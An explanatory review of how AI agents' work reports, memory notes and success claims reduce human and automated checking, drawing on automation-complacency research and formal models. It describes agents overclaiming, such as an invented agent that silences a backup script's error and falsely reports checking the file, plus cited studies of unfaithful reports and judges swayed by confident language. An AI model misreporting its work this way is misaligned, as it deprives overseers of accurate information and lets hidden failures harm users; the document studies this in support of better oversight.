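# How AI reports and outputs change the people and systems that oversee AI

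## Who oversees an AI system and what they see of its work

Overseeing an AI system means noticing and correcting its errors. The person or program that does this, the *overseer*, may be an engineer who hands over a programming task, a doctor who reads a computed risk score, or a second AI system that grades the first. Few overseers watch the work as it happens, so they rely largely on what the system produces, such as recommendations, summaries, statements that a task is done, and notes it keeps for later. These outputs can change how overseers behave as well as inform them, since someone who has read that a problem is solved has less reason to look at it again.

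Psychologists and engineers studied this problem in aircraft cockpits and industrial control rooms long before it arose with AI *agents*, systems that use tools to carry out many steps, such as running code or editing files. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) describe developers who hand a task to a coding agent, leave, and come back to read a report.

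### A backup that still fails

In an invented case, a small company copies its customer database to a storage server every night, and the server keeps each copy for thirty days. The copying script has stopped with an error three nights in a row, so an engineer asks a coding agent to repair it. The agent changes two lines, runs the script once by hand and gets no error. It then tells the engineer, "Fixed. The nightly backup is working again, and I checked the new backup file." It also saves a shorter note for its own later sessions, "Nightly backup repaired." The engineer closes the ticket and stops opening the backup folder, which she had done every morning that week. But the change only suppressed the error message, so the script now finishes each night and leaves an empty file on the server.

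The engineer could consult more than one record of what happened. The *log* is the sequence of tool calls the agent made, including each file it read or edited and each command it ran. The *work report* is the agent's account of what it did and achieved, here the message that begins "Fixed." Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, stress who produces each record. The scaffold, the ordinary software that runs the model and carries out its tool calls, records the log as the calls occur, while the agent writes the report. Theories of trust in automation developed around gauges and displays whose content a designer had chosen, whereas an agent's report comes from the same process it describes.

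One reason to read the report instead of the log is that the report is much shorter. In the real coding sessions that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich analysed, the median session had 59 actions, the median report contained four claims, and on average a report referred to about one action in eleven. Much of this omission is unavoidable, since a report that mentioned everything would be as long as the log. Still, the reports conveyed very little of the work. A language model that tried to list the kinds of action behind a report, given only the report, scored 0.20 on average, where 1 would be a perfect reconstruction.

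In the backup case, the log contains the edit and the trial run but no command that opens the backup file. So "I checked the new backup file" is an *overclaim*, a statement in a work report that the agent's own log contradicts. "The nightly backup is working again" is also false, but it is harder to catch because nothing in the log contradicts it. Someone would have to open the file, or try to restore the database from it, to find out. Yang and colleagues similarly distinguish claims that the records contradict from claims that go further than the records establish, which may still turn out to be true. The empty file is a *silent defect*, an error that passes the available checks and gives no outward sign. All of this can happen without deceit, and Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich decline to infer intent from a mismatch between report and log.

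Yang and colleagues describe a real case similar to the invented one. A user asked an agent to deal with errors about missing database tables. The agent added code to create the tables and said they would now exist before other parts of the program looked for them. The user restarted the server and got the same errors. The agent re-examined its routine only after the user objected, and the routine turned out to discard every block of database commands because each block began with a comment. The recurring errors showed this user that the fix had failed, but the engineer with the empty backup files gets no such signal. How often reports mislead depends on the task and the method of counting. Yang and colleagues found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37% of the 435 reports they sampled, and *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) concludes from its own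 tests that a final report is not a reliable guide to what an agent did.

The note "Nightly backup repaired" is a *memory update*, a note that an agent saves and reads again in later sessions. *Memory Is a Derivation* (2026) defines agent memory as a compact record distilled from earlier interactions and stored for later use. Distilling can remove useful details. The engineer's message mentioned a check that she could have asked about, but the note leaves it out. An agent's memory can also record unconfirmed statements as confirmed. In an audit of two personal agents, *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (2026) found that this had happened to 86 to 100% of the stored suggestions that users had never acknowledged. Users can't easily trace such changes. According to *Where the Evidence Lives* (2026), when a product lets users see the memory store at all, they see its contents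 at one moment and nothing of what the agent discarded.

### Attention, belief and later data

The message "Fixed" changes the engineer's attention, because she no longer opens the backup folder in the morning. It also changes her beliefs: she now thinks a usable copy of last night's database exists, so she may, for instance, approve a risky upgrade that she would otherwise have put off. Finally, it changes the data that later oversight relies on. The ticket system records a successful repair, which counts in the agent's favour when a manager compares agents by their closed tickets. Another agent that reviews the company's readiness for a disk failure reads the memory note and doesn't investigate further. The defect has become a *hidden failure*, an error that counts as a success because nobody checked for it.

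These effects need to be kept apart because they do not always occur together. An engineer may doubt a report but lack the time to check it, or believe it completely and check anyway because company rules require a test restore every month. So an experiment showing that people come to trust a system more does not show that they inspect it less. Some effects are also easier to undo than others. If the engineer opens a file next week and finds it empty, her belief changes at once, but the ticket and the memory note stay the same until somebody corrects them.

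Part of this also applies to an *automated judge*, a model that grades or monitors another model's work. It does not get bored, but it may take its evidence from the same report as the engineer. Yang and colleagues cite earlier work in which such judges relied on surface signs of completion, such as confident closing language. A judge that accepts the report's claim of success is not grading the repair itself, and training the agent on those grades may strengthen its habit of claiming success.

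No single method covers all of this. A formal model can show how an overseer would check if it weighed the time and effort of checking against the chance of an error. A laboratory experiment can show that a report or a long run of reliable service causes people to check less on the task they were given. An audit of logs can show how often reports and memory notes differ from what happened. Field studies can show whether an effect persists in ordinary work, with its deadlines and habits, and surveys can show what overseers think and remember about their own checking. Accident investigations can show how overseers missed a failure in one case, but they don't count the times when the same neglect did no harm.

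### Human in the loop and decision support

*Human in the loop* describes an arrangement in which a person must review or approve an automated output, or can override it. The term covers very different levels of scrutiny, from an engineer who must approve every command before an AI agent runs it to one who could reverse the agent's edit to a script but never opens the file. The arrangement gives someone the authority to correct an error but doesn't ensure that they will notice it.

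In *decision support*, a system gives a score, an alert or a recommendation to a person who makes the decision. For example, some hospital software warns of a possible infection, and the doctor decides on treatment. The agent would also have acted as decision support if it had only proposed its two-line edit and left the engineer to make it. She would then have seen the proposal before anything changed, whereas with an agent that acts on its own, she usually sees an account of what it has already done.

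### Complacency and automation bias

Automation researchers use *complacency* to describe a pattern of monitoring rather than a fault of character. Definitions vary, but Merritt, Ako-Brew and colleagues (2019), in *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, find that they generally share three parts: a person monitors an automated system, checks it less often than some standard requires, and performance failures follow. The engineer meets the first condition once she delegates the repair, and the third when the company needs a backup and has none. Whether she meets the second depends on how often she should have looked, which researchers dispute because it can be sensible to leave a reliable system alone. A workable definition of *complacency* is monitoring an automated system less than its error rate and the stakes warrant, and missing failures as a result.

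*Automation bias* is relying on an automated output instead of looking for and weighing evidence oneself. An engineer could check the backup dashboard diligently every morning and still make this mistake if she accepted its green light as sufficient evidence that the backups were working.

Relying on automation can lead to two kinds of error. An *omission error* is missing a problem that the automated system did not flag. For example, the engineer does not discover the empty files because no alert arrives. A *commission error* is following a wrong recommendation from the system, as when the agent advises her to delete last month's copies to free space, now that new ones are arriving, and she does. *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, by Wickens, Clegg and colleagues, pairs the terms this way, linking missing advice with complacency and incorrect advice with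 automation bias. Merritt and colleagues instead describe an omission error as failing to act on an accurate signal, rather than missing a problem that produced no signal, so error counts from different studies do not always measure the same thing. Researchers also tended to study complacency and automation bias separately until a 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, set out a single model for both.

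### Bainbridge's ironies of automation

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a short paper about process plants and flight decks, makes the classic argument about what automation leaves for people to do. A designer who thinks operators are unreliable automates whatever can be automated and leaves them an arbitrary collection of tasks. The operator must watch the automatic system and, when it goes wrong, take over or call someone who can. Bainbridge argues that automation makes people worse at both watching and taking over.

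Vigilance experiments found that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention on an uneventful display for more than about half an hour. An alarm can do the monitoring instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm is broken. Some plants tried to force attention by having operators copy readings into a logbook, but Bainbridge observes that people can write numbers down without noticing what they are. Even a perfectly attentive operator could not check the computer's decisions as it makes them, because the plant installed it to decide faster than a person and take more factors into account. The operator can only judge whether the decisions look acceptable, and if human judgement was not good enough to make a decision, it is unclear why it would be good enough to accept one.

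Taking over from an automatic system requires skills that the operator no longer practises. Someone who once controlled the process smoothly may, after long monitoring, overcorrect and make it swing above and below its target. Operators also forget how the plant behaves, because people recall best what they use often. They need to know the plant's present state too, which takes time. Operators who ran plants by hand would come in 15 to 30 minutes before taking over to get a feel for what the process was doing. An automatic system tends to hand back control when something unusual is already happening, so the operator needs more skill than average despite having had less recent practice. The first people to supervise automation had been manual operators and could rely on the skills they already had. Bainbridge doubted that later generations could, and concluded that the most successful systems,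 those that rarely need a person, might need the greatest investment in training.

She also warned that automatic control can hide a failure by compensating for it until it can no longer be controlled, and advised that automatic systems should fail obviously. The agent's edit to the backup script instead made an obvious failure silent.

Bainbridge's paper argues from other people's studies of operators, and parts of it fit the engineer poorly. She does not have to watch a dial continuously, and she can read the log later. The points about practice and acceptance apply better. An engineer who delegates every script gets fewer chances to learn what a faulty one looks like, and she may have called in the agent because she could not find the fault herself. Bainbridge suggested a period of hands-on control in each shift, or simulator practice where that was impractical. She advised against making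 the computer fail more often to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting it.

### Out of the loop

Later researchers called the takeover difficulty the *out-of-the-loop performance problem*. *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* (Gouraud, Delorme and Berberian, 2017) reviews the work on it. An operator who is out of the loop has lost some situation awareness, which is the ability to perceive what is happening, understand what it means and predict what will come next. They may be slow to detect a failure, decide whether to step in and find the right action, or may fail to do these things at all. The review cites a study in which air traffic controllers who passively watched recorded traffic were poor at spotting conflicts between aircraft. It also cites the crash of an Eastern Airlines jet whose crew, occupied with a cockpit light, did not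 notice that the autopilot had disengaged and the aircraft was slowly descending.

It is less certain how people use the attention that automation frees. In one simulator study, pilots had more thoughts unrelated to the flight when automation was high and they did not need to interact with the system, although they could have used the time to plan ahead. Gouraud and colleagues suspect that this mind wandering is linked to complacency but leave open which causes the other. They also acknowledge that the out-of-the-loop problem remains hard to measure after decades of research.

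By the fourth week after the repair, the backup engineer has lost all the parts of situation awareness. She has not seen the empty files, and if she did, she would not know which line of the script produced them, because she did not write the change. She also does not foresee that the server, which deletes copies after thirty days, is about to delete the last good one. Bainbridge thought people were impressive problem solvers when they are not rushed, and the engineer could probably trace the fault from the log in an afternoon. But once the server has deleted that copy, tracing the fault will no longer bring back the data.

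## Models of how reports of success reduce checking

The backup engineer stopped opening the folder because of one message. The more often the agent would send the same message after a failed repair, the less it should change an overseer's mind. Formal models specify exactly how much it should. They can also show when a check is worth the effort and what happens to the records once people check less. Their results follow from their assumptions and are not evidence of how people behave.

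### How much a report should change a belief

Suppose an agent gets 90% of its tasks right, and reports "done" on 99% of the tasks it got right and 80% of the tasks it got wrong. Out of 1,000 tasks, it reports "done" on 891 of the 900 it got right and 80 of the 100 it got wrong. So of the 971 tasks reported as "done", 891, or 91.8%, are right. An overseer could have been 90% confident before reading the report, so it adds less than two percentage points to her confidence.

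Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, gives the same answer in one step. The odds that the work is right start at 9 to 1. Multiplying them by the ratio of 99% to 80%, about 1.24, gives roughly 11 to 1. The report affects the odds only through that ratio. If an agent reported "done" after every task, the ratio would be 1 and the report would carry no information, however good the agent was.

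An overseer might instead assume that the agent reports "done" on only 10% of the tasks it gets wrong. Her likelihood ratio is 9.9, her odds rise to 89 to 1, and she is 98.9% confident that the work is correct. She puts the remaining chance of an error at 1.1%, when it is really 8.2%, more than seven times as high. Her arithmetic is sound and only one of her inputs is wrong, but she has little chance of learning its true value, because she would have to check work that the agent had already reported as done.

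An admission of failure is far more informative than a report of success. Of the 29 tasks in 1,000 that the agent does not report as done, 20 are wrong. But an overseer who checked only those 29 tasks would find a fifth of the errors.

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) expresses the probability of false acceptance as the chance that the work is wrong times the chance that a verifier accepts it when it is wrong. If 10% of tasks are done wrong and the agent marks 80% of those "done", an overseer who accepts everything marked "done" will falsely accept 8% of all tasks. The 80% is invented but plausible. In *Done Is Not Correct* (2026), agents working in engineering design software claimed success in 98% of single-attempt runs but succeeded in 64%.

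A second check helps only if it fails on different tasks from the agent. Suppose an automated judge passes all the right work and half of the wrong work, and its errors are unrelated to the agent's. It would let through 40 of the 80 wrong tasks marked "done" and cut the risk from 8.2% to 4.3%. A judge that accepted every report would let through all 80. For this reason, *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* recommends measuring directly how far the errors of worker and judge overlap. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that when whole organisations use AI to verify AI, the measured share of verifiable work can hold steady while true reliability falls, because the checker and the worker fail on the same tasks.

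### When a check repays its cost

Under the simplest rule, an overseer should check when the chance of an error times the loss it would cause exceeds the cost of checking. With a loss of 100 and a cost of 5, the threshold is a 5% chance of error. The true risk after a report of "done" is 8.2%, so a check is worthwhile. The trusting overseer estimates the risk at 1.1% and skips the check. Each skipped check saves her 5 but loses her 8.2 on average.

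The risk before the report was 10%, which was also high enough to justify a check. So an overseer who reads the report correctly still checks, and she skips the check only if she misreads it and puts the risk below the threshold.

This rule assumes that a check finds every error and prevents the whole loss. A check that finds half the errors would prevent an average loss of 4.1, which is less than the check costs, so even a well-informed overseer would skip it. She would also skip a perfect check if most of the loss fell on someone else. For example, a reviewer who would bear 40 of the 100 has a threshold of 12.5%.

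*Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) develops this conflict of interest into a fuller model. A worker decides whether to delegate a task to an AI system and how much effort to put into verifying the output, while the worker's institution has its own gains and losses from the result. In the model, the worker's best choice is almost always to delegate completely or not at all. A tiny difference in skill at catching errors can therefore move a worker abruptly from doing the task manually to delegating it, or from verifying the AI's output to accepting it unchecked. Workers who are poor at catching errors may then delegate too much from the institution's point of view, even though they are rational and know how accurate the AI is. The main model covers a single task, so it can't represent trust that builds up over months.

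*When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) compares accepting an AI's answer with redoing the work, for a person who earns a reward for a correct result, incurs a penalty for a wrong one, and spends effort only when working alone. This person should accept the AI's answer unless their own accuracy exceeds the AI's by more than the effort cost divided by the sum of the reward and penalty. If effort costs 5 and the reward and penalty add up to 100, the margin is five percentage points. Someone who gets 96% right by hand should therefore accept work that is 91.8% likely to be right, even though their own would be more accurate. Someone who gets 98% right should redo that work, but won't if a report has persuaded them that it is 98.9% likely to be right.

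A person who checks can also choose how long to spend on it. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) models checking as a search in which the chance that an existing defect remains unfound falls exponentially with time. Let κ be the average minutes needed to find an existing defect, R the minutes needed to repair it, and c the minutes lost later if nobody finds it. Checking is worthwhile only when the error rate q exceeds the threshold q* = κ/(c − R), and the best checking time is then κ ln(q/q*). In Lijo's example, κ is 5, R is 10 and c is 600, so the threshold is 0.85%.

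With the error rates from the Bayes example in these formulas, an overseer who knows the true risk of 8.2% checks for about 11 minutes and lets through a defect in 0.85% of tasks. An overseer who believes the risk is 1.1% checks for a little over one minute and lets through a defect in 6.3% of tasks. She saves more than ten minutes of checking per task, but the extra defects later take up about 33 minutes per task, often of somebody else's time, for a net loss of about 22 minutes.

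The model also implies that, as long as checking is worthwhile, a well-informed overseer lets defects through at the threshold rate, whatever the AI's error rate. A more accurate AI therefore makes the work faster but doesn't reduce the rate at which defects get through. Making defects easier to find does reduce it. Underestimating the AI's error rate can also do more harm than overestimating it. With the same values, an overseer who underestimates it tenfold loses 33.5 minutes a task when the AI errs often enough, while one who overestimates it tenfold loses 7.

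The exact formulas depend on the exponential search, but Lijo proves that under any pattern of detection, too much trust never slows the work or reduces the number of defects that escape. A small experiment with no human participants tested this on a language model that reviewed drafts against company filings. When the instructions gave the drafter's error rate as a tenth of its true value, the reviewer checked seven fewer of the nine figures, and a wrong figure got through in 22.5% of briefs instead of none. The reviewer tended to check everything or nothing, whereas the mathematical model predicts a gradual change.

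The timing of a report matters as well as its accuracy. If an agent goes wrong at step three of thirty and reports only at the end, the user may have to trace the error and have the agent repeat nearly everything. *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025) models when to ask the user for confirmation as a trade-off between the time taken by interruptions and the time wasted by finding errors late. In a test with 48 participants, checks timed using this model shortened tasks by 13.54% compared with a single check at the end, and 39 participants preferred them.

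Checking less is not in itself a mistake. *Does AI Help or Harm?* (2026) cites a model by Boyacı and colleagues in which a person receives a machine prediction and then decides how much effort to spend examining the case. In a simple two-option setting, the prediction never lowers the quality of the decision. But the person in this model weighs the prediction optimally, unlike the trusting overseer.

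### Paying people to find rare errors

An employer can try to make checking worthwhile by paying a bonus for each correct result, but the bonus has to grow as errors become rarer. If a full check takes effort worth 5 to a worker and one output in ten is wrong, checking raises the chance of earning the bonus by ten percentage points, so the bonus must be at least 50. At an error rate of 1% it must be at least 500, and at 0.1% at least 5,000.

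Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, prove a general version. To sustain a given level of effort from a risk-neutral worker, a payment that is linear in accuracy must grow at least in proportion to 1/p, where p is the AI's error rate, and a nonlinear payment must grow at least with the logarithm of 1/p. Both bounds rise without limit as errors become rarer, so no payment based on accuracy alone avoids the problem. The workers in their model know the error rate, but a misleading success report would make the problem worse because workers respond to the rate they believe. A worker who believes the rate is 1.1% needs a bonus of about 450, compared with 61 for one who believes it is 8.2%.

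Bastani and Cachon, who first formalised the problem, called it the human-AI contracting paradox. Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* says that, as a result, a firm may rationally prefer a less reliable system because it keeps people engaged.

Yin and colleagues propose planting errors instead. If 5% of tasks contain a planted error and workers earn a bonus only for catching those, a bonus of 100 makes checking worth the effort, however rare the AI's natural errors become. This works only if workers can't tell planted errors from real ones. It also resembles a practice Bainbridge advised against, making a computer fail more often to keep operators alert, except that the employer keeps a list of the planted errors and tells workers how often to expect them. The model accounts for effort and pay but not for how repeated deliberate errors affect trust.

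### Counting unchecked work as success

Suppose an agent completes 100 tasks and gets 10 wrong, and an overseer checks 20 at random. On average she finds 2 errors, and the other 8 are hidden failures. If she counts every task without a known error as a success, she records an error rate of 2%. She would get the true rate, 10%, by dividing the 2 errors by the 20 tasks she checked.

At a loss of 100 and a checking cost of 5, a 2% risk is below the threshold, so from the record she appears to be checking too much. If she halves the number of checks, she finds one error on average and records a rate of 1%, which seems to justify her decision. The recorded rate equals the true rate multiplied by the share of tasks she checked, so it falls whenever she checks less.

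| Tasks checked out of 100 | Errors found on average | Recorded error rate | Hidden failures on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2 | 2% | 8 |
| 10 | 1 | 1% | 9 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.5% | 9.5 |
| 0 | 0 | 0% | 10 |

Dividing by the number checked removes this bias but not the effect of chance. In about one month out of ten, 20 random checks will miss all 10 errors. Lijo uses a standard statistical bound to calculate how many consecutive clean checks would justify stopping. A 5% threshold requires 59, and the 0.85% threshold in the search example requires 352.

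The checks must also be random. If the overseer of the 1,000 tasks in the Bayes example checks only the 29 that the agent does not report as done, she finds 20 errors. That is 69% of the tasks she checked and 2% of all tasks, and neither figure is close to the true error rate of 10%.

A similar problem arises when a person corrects a computer's outlines on an image and the program learns from the corrections. A part the person left alone may be correct, or they may have overlooked it, found it ambiguous or put it off. *From Human Corrections to Learned Segmentations* (2026) therefore treats displaying, inspecting and accepting as separate events. Most ticket systems would need the same distinction before anyone could calculate an error rate from them, because "closed" can mean any of the three.

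Human memory may fill the same gap in the same way. In three experiments on learning from selective feedback, *What is coded into memory in the absence of outcome feedback?* (2010) found support for the idea that when people don't see an outcome, they store the one they thought most likely. When nine tasks in ten are right, the most likely outcome is success, so an overseer with this habit would remember all 80 unchecked tasks as successes. The idea comes from *Constructivist Coding*, a 2007 study by Elwin and colleagues, who also found that selective feedback did not impair people's later performance. The habit may therefore do no harm in some settings. Neither study was about overseeing AI.

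*Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (Biswas, 2026) simulates how users affect one another's checking. Its 400 simulated users repeatedly solve a task alone, accept an AI answer, or verify it. They learn the truth about an answer only if they verify it. If they accept it unchecked, they receive a weaker signal that is biased towards success. Their over-reliance score, which weights unchecked use by how bad the answer was, was about 0.30 when they ignored one another's habits and about 0.51 when seeing colleagues skip verification made skipping more attractive.

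A simplified equation in the paper suggests that such a group could shift suddenly from mostly checking answers to mostly accepting them unchecked. The share u of users who accept answers unchecked settles where u = σ(θ(su − c)). The logistic function σ turns any number into a share between 0 and 1, s is the strength of colleagues' influence, c is the advantage of being careful, and θ measures how decisively people act on small differences. With θ = 10, s = 0.6 and c = 0.3, the equation has two stable solutions, at 7% and 93%. A group could end up at either level with the same AI and the same incentives, depending on where it started. The full simulation showed no such jump, because its users differed from one another and the advantage of care changed as they learned. Making verification visible to colleagues reversed the collapse in the simulation.

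### The urn model of predictive policing

Overseers often use past errors to decide where to look next, which creates another feedback loop. The best-known model of this loop comes from policing. Some police forces use software to predict where crime will occur, send officers there, and feed what the officers find back into the software. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models this process with an urn of coloured balls.

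One officer covers two areas, A and B, and the aim is to patrol each in proportion to its crime. An urn holds red balls for A and black balls for B. Each day someone draws a ball at random, sends the officer to the area of that colour and puts the ball back, adding another of the same colour if the officer discovers a crime. The share of red balls is both the system's estimate of A's share of crime and the probability that the officer goes to A the next day.

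The assumptions favour the software. The officer discovers crime at the true local rate, and the software keeps only a count. An area without an officer produces no data. Even so, if the two areas have equal crime rates, their long-run shares of patrols depend on luck, because early finds in one area bring more visits and so more finds. Starting from one ball of each colour, every long-run split from 0% to 100% is equally likely, and the system does not correct towards an equal split.

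Small differences in crime rates have an even stronger effect. With a rate of 10% in A and 11% in B, the officer eventually goes only to B, although A should receive 48% of the patrols. B's slight advantage compounds because the chance that the next recorded crime comes from A depends on A's crime rate multiplied by its current share of visits. In simulations based on estimated drug use in Oakland, the area with the most recorded incidents ended up with all the patrols, although its fair share was 56.7%.

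Residents also report crimes, whether or not an officer is there. These reports weaken the loop but don't remove it. If reports carry as much weight as discoveries and both follow the true rates, the formula gives A 46% of the patrols when the crime rates are 10% and 11%, close to the correct 48%. The error grows with the difference in crime rates.

Ensign and colleagues also offer a correction. If the officer goes to an area 90% of the time, the software should discard 90% of the crimes discovered there. This cancels the effect of the extra visits, and in simulations it made the urns settle at the correct shares. When the researchers filtered the input to PredPol, a commercial policing program, its predictions kept fluctuating, but around the correct share. The correction may fail if discovered and reported crimes do not follow the true crime rate, and real crime reporting varies by area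 and type of crime.

The urn model can be applied to AI oversight by replacing the two areas with two kinds of task and the officer with a reviewer. Suppose an agent gets 10% of its database repairs and 11% of its spreadsheet edits wrong, and the reviewer chooses what to check according to where earlier checks found errors. In the long run she checks only spreadsheet edits, so she stops finding errors in the database repairs. User complaints correspond to residents' reports and can weaken this loop, but a silent defect such as the empty backup file produces no complaints, so the loop is not weakened for the errors that are hardest to notice. A real review team could avoid this by setting a minimum number of checks for each kind of task, a rule the urn model lacks because its officer follows the draw mechanically.

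### Predictions that change their own data

The urn only adds to a count, but a more general theory covers models retrained on data that their own predictions have affected. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls a prediction *performative* when acting on it changes the outcome. For example, a bank that considers an applicant risky may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely.

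Let θ be a model's parameters and D(θ) the data that result when people act on its predictions. Retraining means repeatedly fitting a new model to the data that resulted from the previous one. A model is *performatively stable* if retraining on D(θ) gives θ again.

Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining settles at a single stable point if the data do not react too strongly to the model's predictions. Their condition is ε < γ/β, where the *sensitivity* ε limits how much the data can change when the model changes. The other two terms describe the loss, which is the penalty for prediction errors that training tries to minimise. γ measures how sharply the loss curves upward away from its minimum, and β limits how fast its slope changes as the model or the data change. Each round of retraining multiplies the distance to the stable point by at most εβ/γ, so the models converge when that number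 is below 1.

If any of the three conditions fails, retraining may never settle. In one of their examples, predicting a high value makes the outcome 0 and predicting a low value makes it 1, so successive models alternate between 0 and 1 forever. A hospital alert could have a similar effect if it led to prompt treatment that prevented the infection, because the record would then show a false alarm. Convexity, the requirement behind γ, also fits neural networks poorly. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) relaxes it by using a different definition of sensitivity.

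A stable model is not always the best one. Perdomo and colleagues illustrate this with a coin whose bias away from even odds grows with the bias a forecaster predicts. If the bias is 0.2 plus a fifth of the predicted bias, retraining settles on a prediction of 0.25. A prediction of 0.33 would do better, because it would make the coin more biased and therefore easier to predict. Under suitable conditions, the stable and best models are close together.

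The theory applies to hidden failures. Suppose a company forecasts next month's recorded error rate and checks twice that share of its agent's tasks, while the true error rate stays at 10%. If it forecasts 10%, it checks 20% of tasks and records errors in 2% of all tasks. Its next forecast is 2%, so it checks 4% of tasks and records a rate of 0.4%. With squared error as the loss, γ/β is 1 and ε is 0.2, so the condition holds and retraining settles at a forecast of zero, with no checks and no recorded errors. The forecast then matches the records even though one task in ten is still wrong, because the condition guarantees only that predictions agree with the data, whether or not the data are accurate.

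Suppose the company instead checks every task when the forecast is above 5% and none when it is below. The data now jump at the threshold, so the theorem no longer applies. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) notes that such jumps are common wherever people act on a prediction only when it passes a threshold, and that there may then be no stable point. This company has two stable points, at 10% and zero. A forecast of 10% leads it to check everything and record 10%. The trusting overseer's forecast of 1.1% leads it to check nothing and record zero, so her mistake produces evidence that seems to confirm it.

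Perdomo and colleagues assume that the same model always leads to the same data, whatever happened before. That assumption fails if an overseer's trust grows with each month without a reported problem, or if the overseer starts checking again after an unexpected failure. At the company that checks nothing, errors will reappear in the data only if something else prompts a check, such as a rule requiring a monthly test restore.

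## Laboratory experiments on watching reliable automation

A model can calculate how much checking of automation would be worthwhile, but measuring how much people actually check requires an experiment. Psychologists have mostly used simulated cockpits, because the experimenter can decide when the automation fails and count how many failures a person notices.

### Steady and changing reliability

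*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reported the first measurements of this kind, from two experiments with 40 non-pilots. Participants flew a simulated aircraft on a personal computer in four 30-minute sessions. They had to keep a drifting marker on target by hand and manage the fuel supply while an automated routine monitored the engine gauges and dealt with malfunctions. The routine missed some malfunctions, which participants had to notice and correct themselves.

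The researchers varied the routine's reliability, meaning the share of malfunctions it caught. It stayed at 87.5% for some participants and 56.25% for others, and for the rest it alternated between the two levels every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, participants with a steady routine noticed only about a third of the malfunctions it missed, while those with a changing routine noticed about four-fifths. According to Gouraud and colleagues, people who watched the gauges without any automation caught more than 70%, so participants with the changing routine were about as watchful as people with no automation.

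The comparison is between steady and changing reliability, not between good and bad automation. One of the steady routines missed nearly half of all malfunctions, and anyone who weighed the effort of checking against the consequences of a miss should have watched it closely. The quality of the automation also has some effect. Merritt and colleagues cite an experiment in which people noticed more failures when the automation was less reliable, although even with poor automation they noticed fewer than when they did the task by hand.

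When Parasuraman and colleagues removed the tracking and fuel tasks, so that participants only had to monitor the routine, they detected its failures very efficiently, whether its reliability was steady or changing. Tedium alone therefore does not explain why participants missed failures when they had other work to do.

Merritt and colleagues describe two attempts to improve monitoring by moving the automated display to the centre of the screen, in case participants were missing the gauges because they were outside the area where participants looked as they flew. Neither attempt worked. A person can apparently have a gauge in view without attending to it.

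### A single failure

The routine in the 1993 experiments failed many times an hour, far more often than anyone would tolerate in an aircraft. Gouraud and colleagues mention systems that fail once in 10 million hours of use. An operator who worked 2,000 hours a year would see one such failure every 5,000 years, on average.

In *Monitoring an Automated System for a Single Failure*, Molloy and Parasuraman (1996) had the automation fail only once. They used a simple monitoring task, a complex one with no other work, and the same kind of complex task alongside other work. On the simple task and on the complex task with other work, more people noticed the failure if it came in the first ten minutes of a 30-minute session than if it came in the last ten. On the complex task with no other work, people noticed it equally well early and late.

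The decline on the simple task complicates the finding that people monitor well when they have nothing else to do. The decline looks like the ordinary loss of vigilance that Bainbridge described, which the complex task may have been interesting enough to prevent. It seems, then, that an overseer can miss a failure because of either boredom or competing work.

Bailey and Scerbo (2007) extended the design to a single failure across three sessions. Participants flew manually while monitoring several simulated aircraft displays, and the researchers varied the system's reliability and the difficulty of the monitoring. Their results suggest that people monitor highly reliable systems less well when the monitoring is more complex and when they have long experience with the system.

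These experiments give only rough estimates of the detection rate, which is hard to avoid when each participant sees one failure and so contributes a single yes or no. The failures are also still far more frequent than in real equipment, since one failure in 30 minutes is 20 million times the rate of one in 10 million hours.

### Attention and the degree of automation

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) brings this work together and argues that complacency and automation bias overlap because both depend on where people direct their attention. A pilot who stops looking at the engine gauges and a doctor who reads a computed diagnosis without looking at the scan are both neglecting the raw information. In the paper's model, this neglect can reinforce itself. As long as nothing visibly goes wrong, each success makes it seem safer to look less, and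 a person who looks less is less likely to see the failure that would correct the habit.

The review also found complacency in experts as well as novices, and concluded that simple practice does not overcome it. Automation bias affected teams as well as individuals, and neither training nor instructions prevented it. This suggests that companies are unlikely to solve the problem by reminding staff to be careful.

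An explanation based on attention does not require high trust in the automation, because, as Merritt and colleagues point out, a heavy workload can pull attention away from a system even when people trust it little. They wrote two short questionnaires, one about using automation to ease a workload and one about the need to monitor it, and gave them to 475 people online. Only the answers about monitoring were significantly related to how often people said they would check an automated system in imagined situations. The correlation was moderate (0.42 in absolute value), and both measures were self-reports, so the study did not test how people actually behaved.

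If attention follows the work people still have to do, it should depend on how much of the work the automation takes over. Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues (2014) tested this in *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation*, a meta-analysis of 18 experiments. They ranked automated systems by *degree of automation*, which is higher when a system handles later stages of a task or does more within a stage. The stages, in order, are gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out.

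With more automation, people performed better as long as the system worked, and their workload tended to fall. They performed worse when it failed, and they knew less about what was going on. If failures are rare enough, the gains could still exceed the losses. The harm was most likely when a system went beyond analysing information and began to select actions. For example, a program that lists the likely causes of a failed backup only analyses information, while an agent that picks a cause and edits the script selects an action. Onnasch and colleagues found this boundary by comparing experiments that differed in many other ways, so the pattern is worth taking seriously but is not a measured threshold.

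### Does a missed failure prove complacency?

Most of these experiments infer complacency from missed failures. Moray and Inagaki objected in 2000 that even an operator who divides attention perfectly among several instruments will sometimes be looking elsewhere when a fault appears. To show that someone was complacent, a researcher must therefore show that they looked less often than they should have. But according to SKYbrary, an online reference on aviation safety, nobody has a rigorous way to define the best rate of looking in this kind of supervision.

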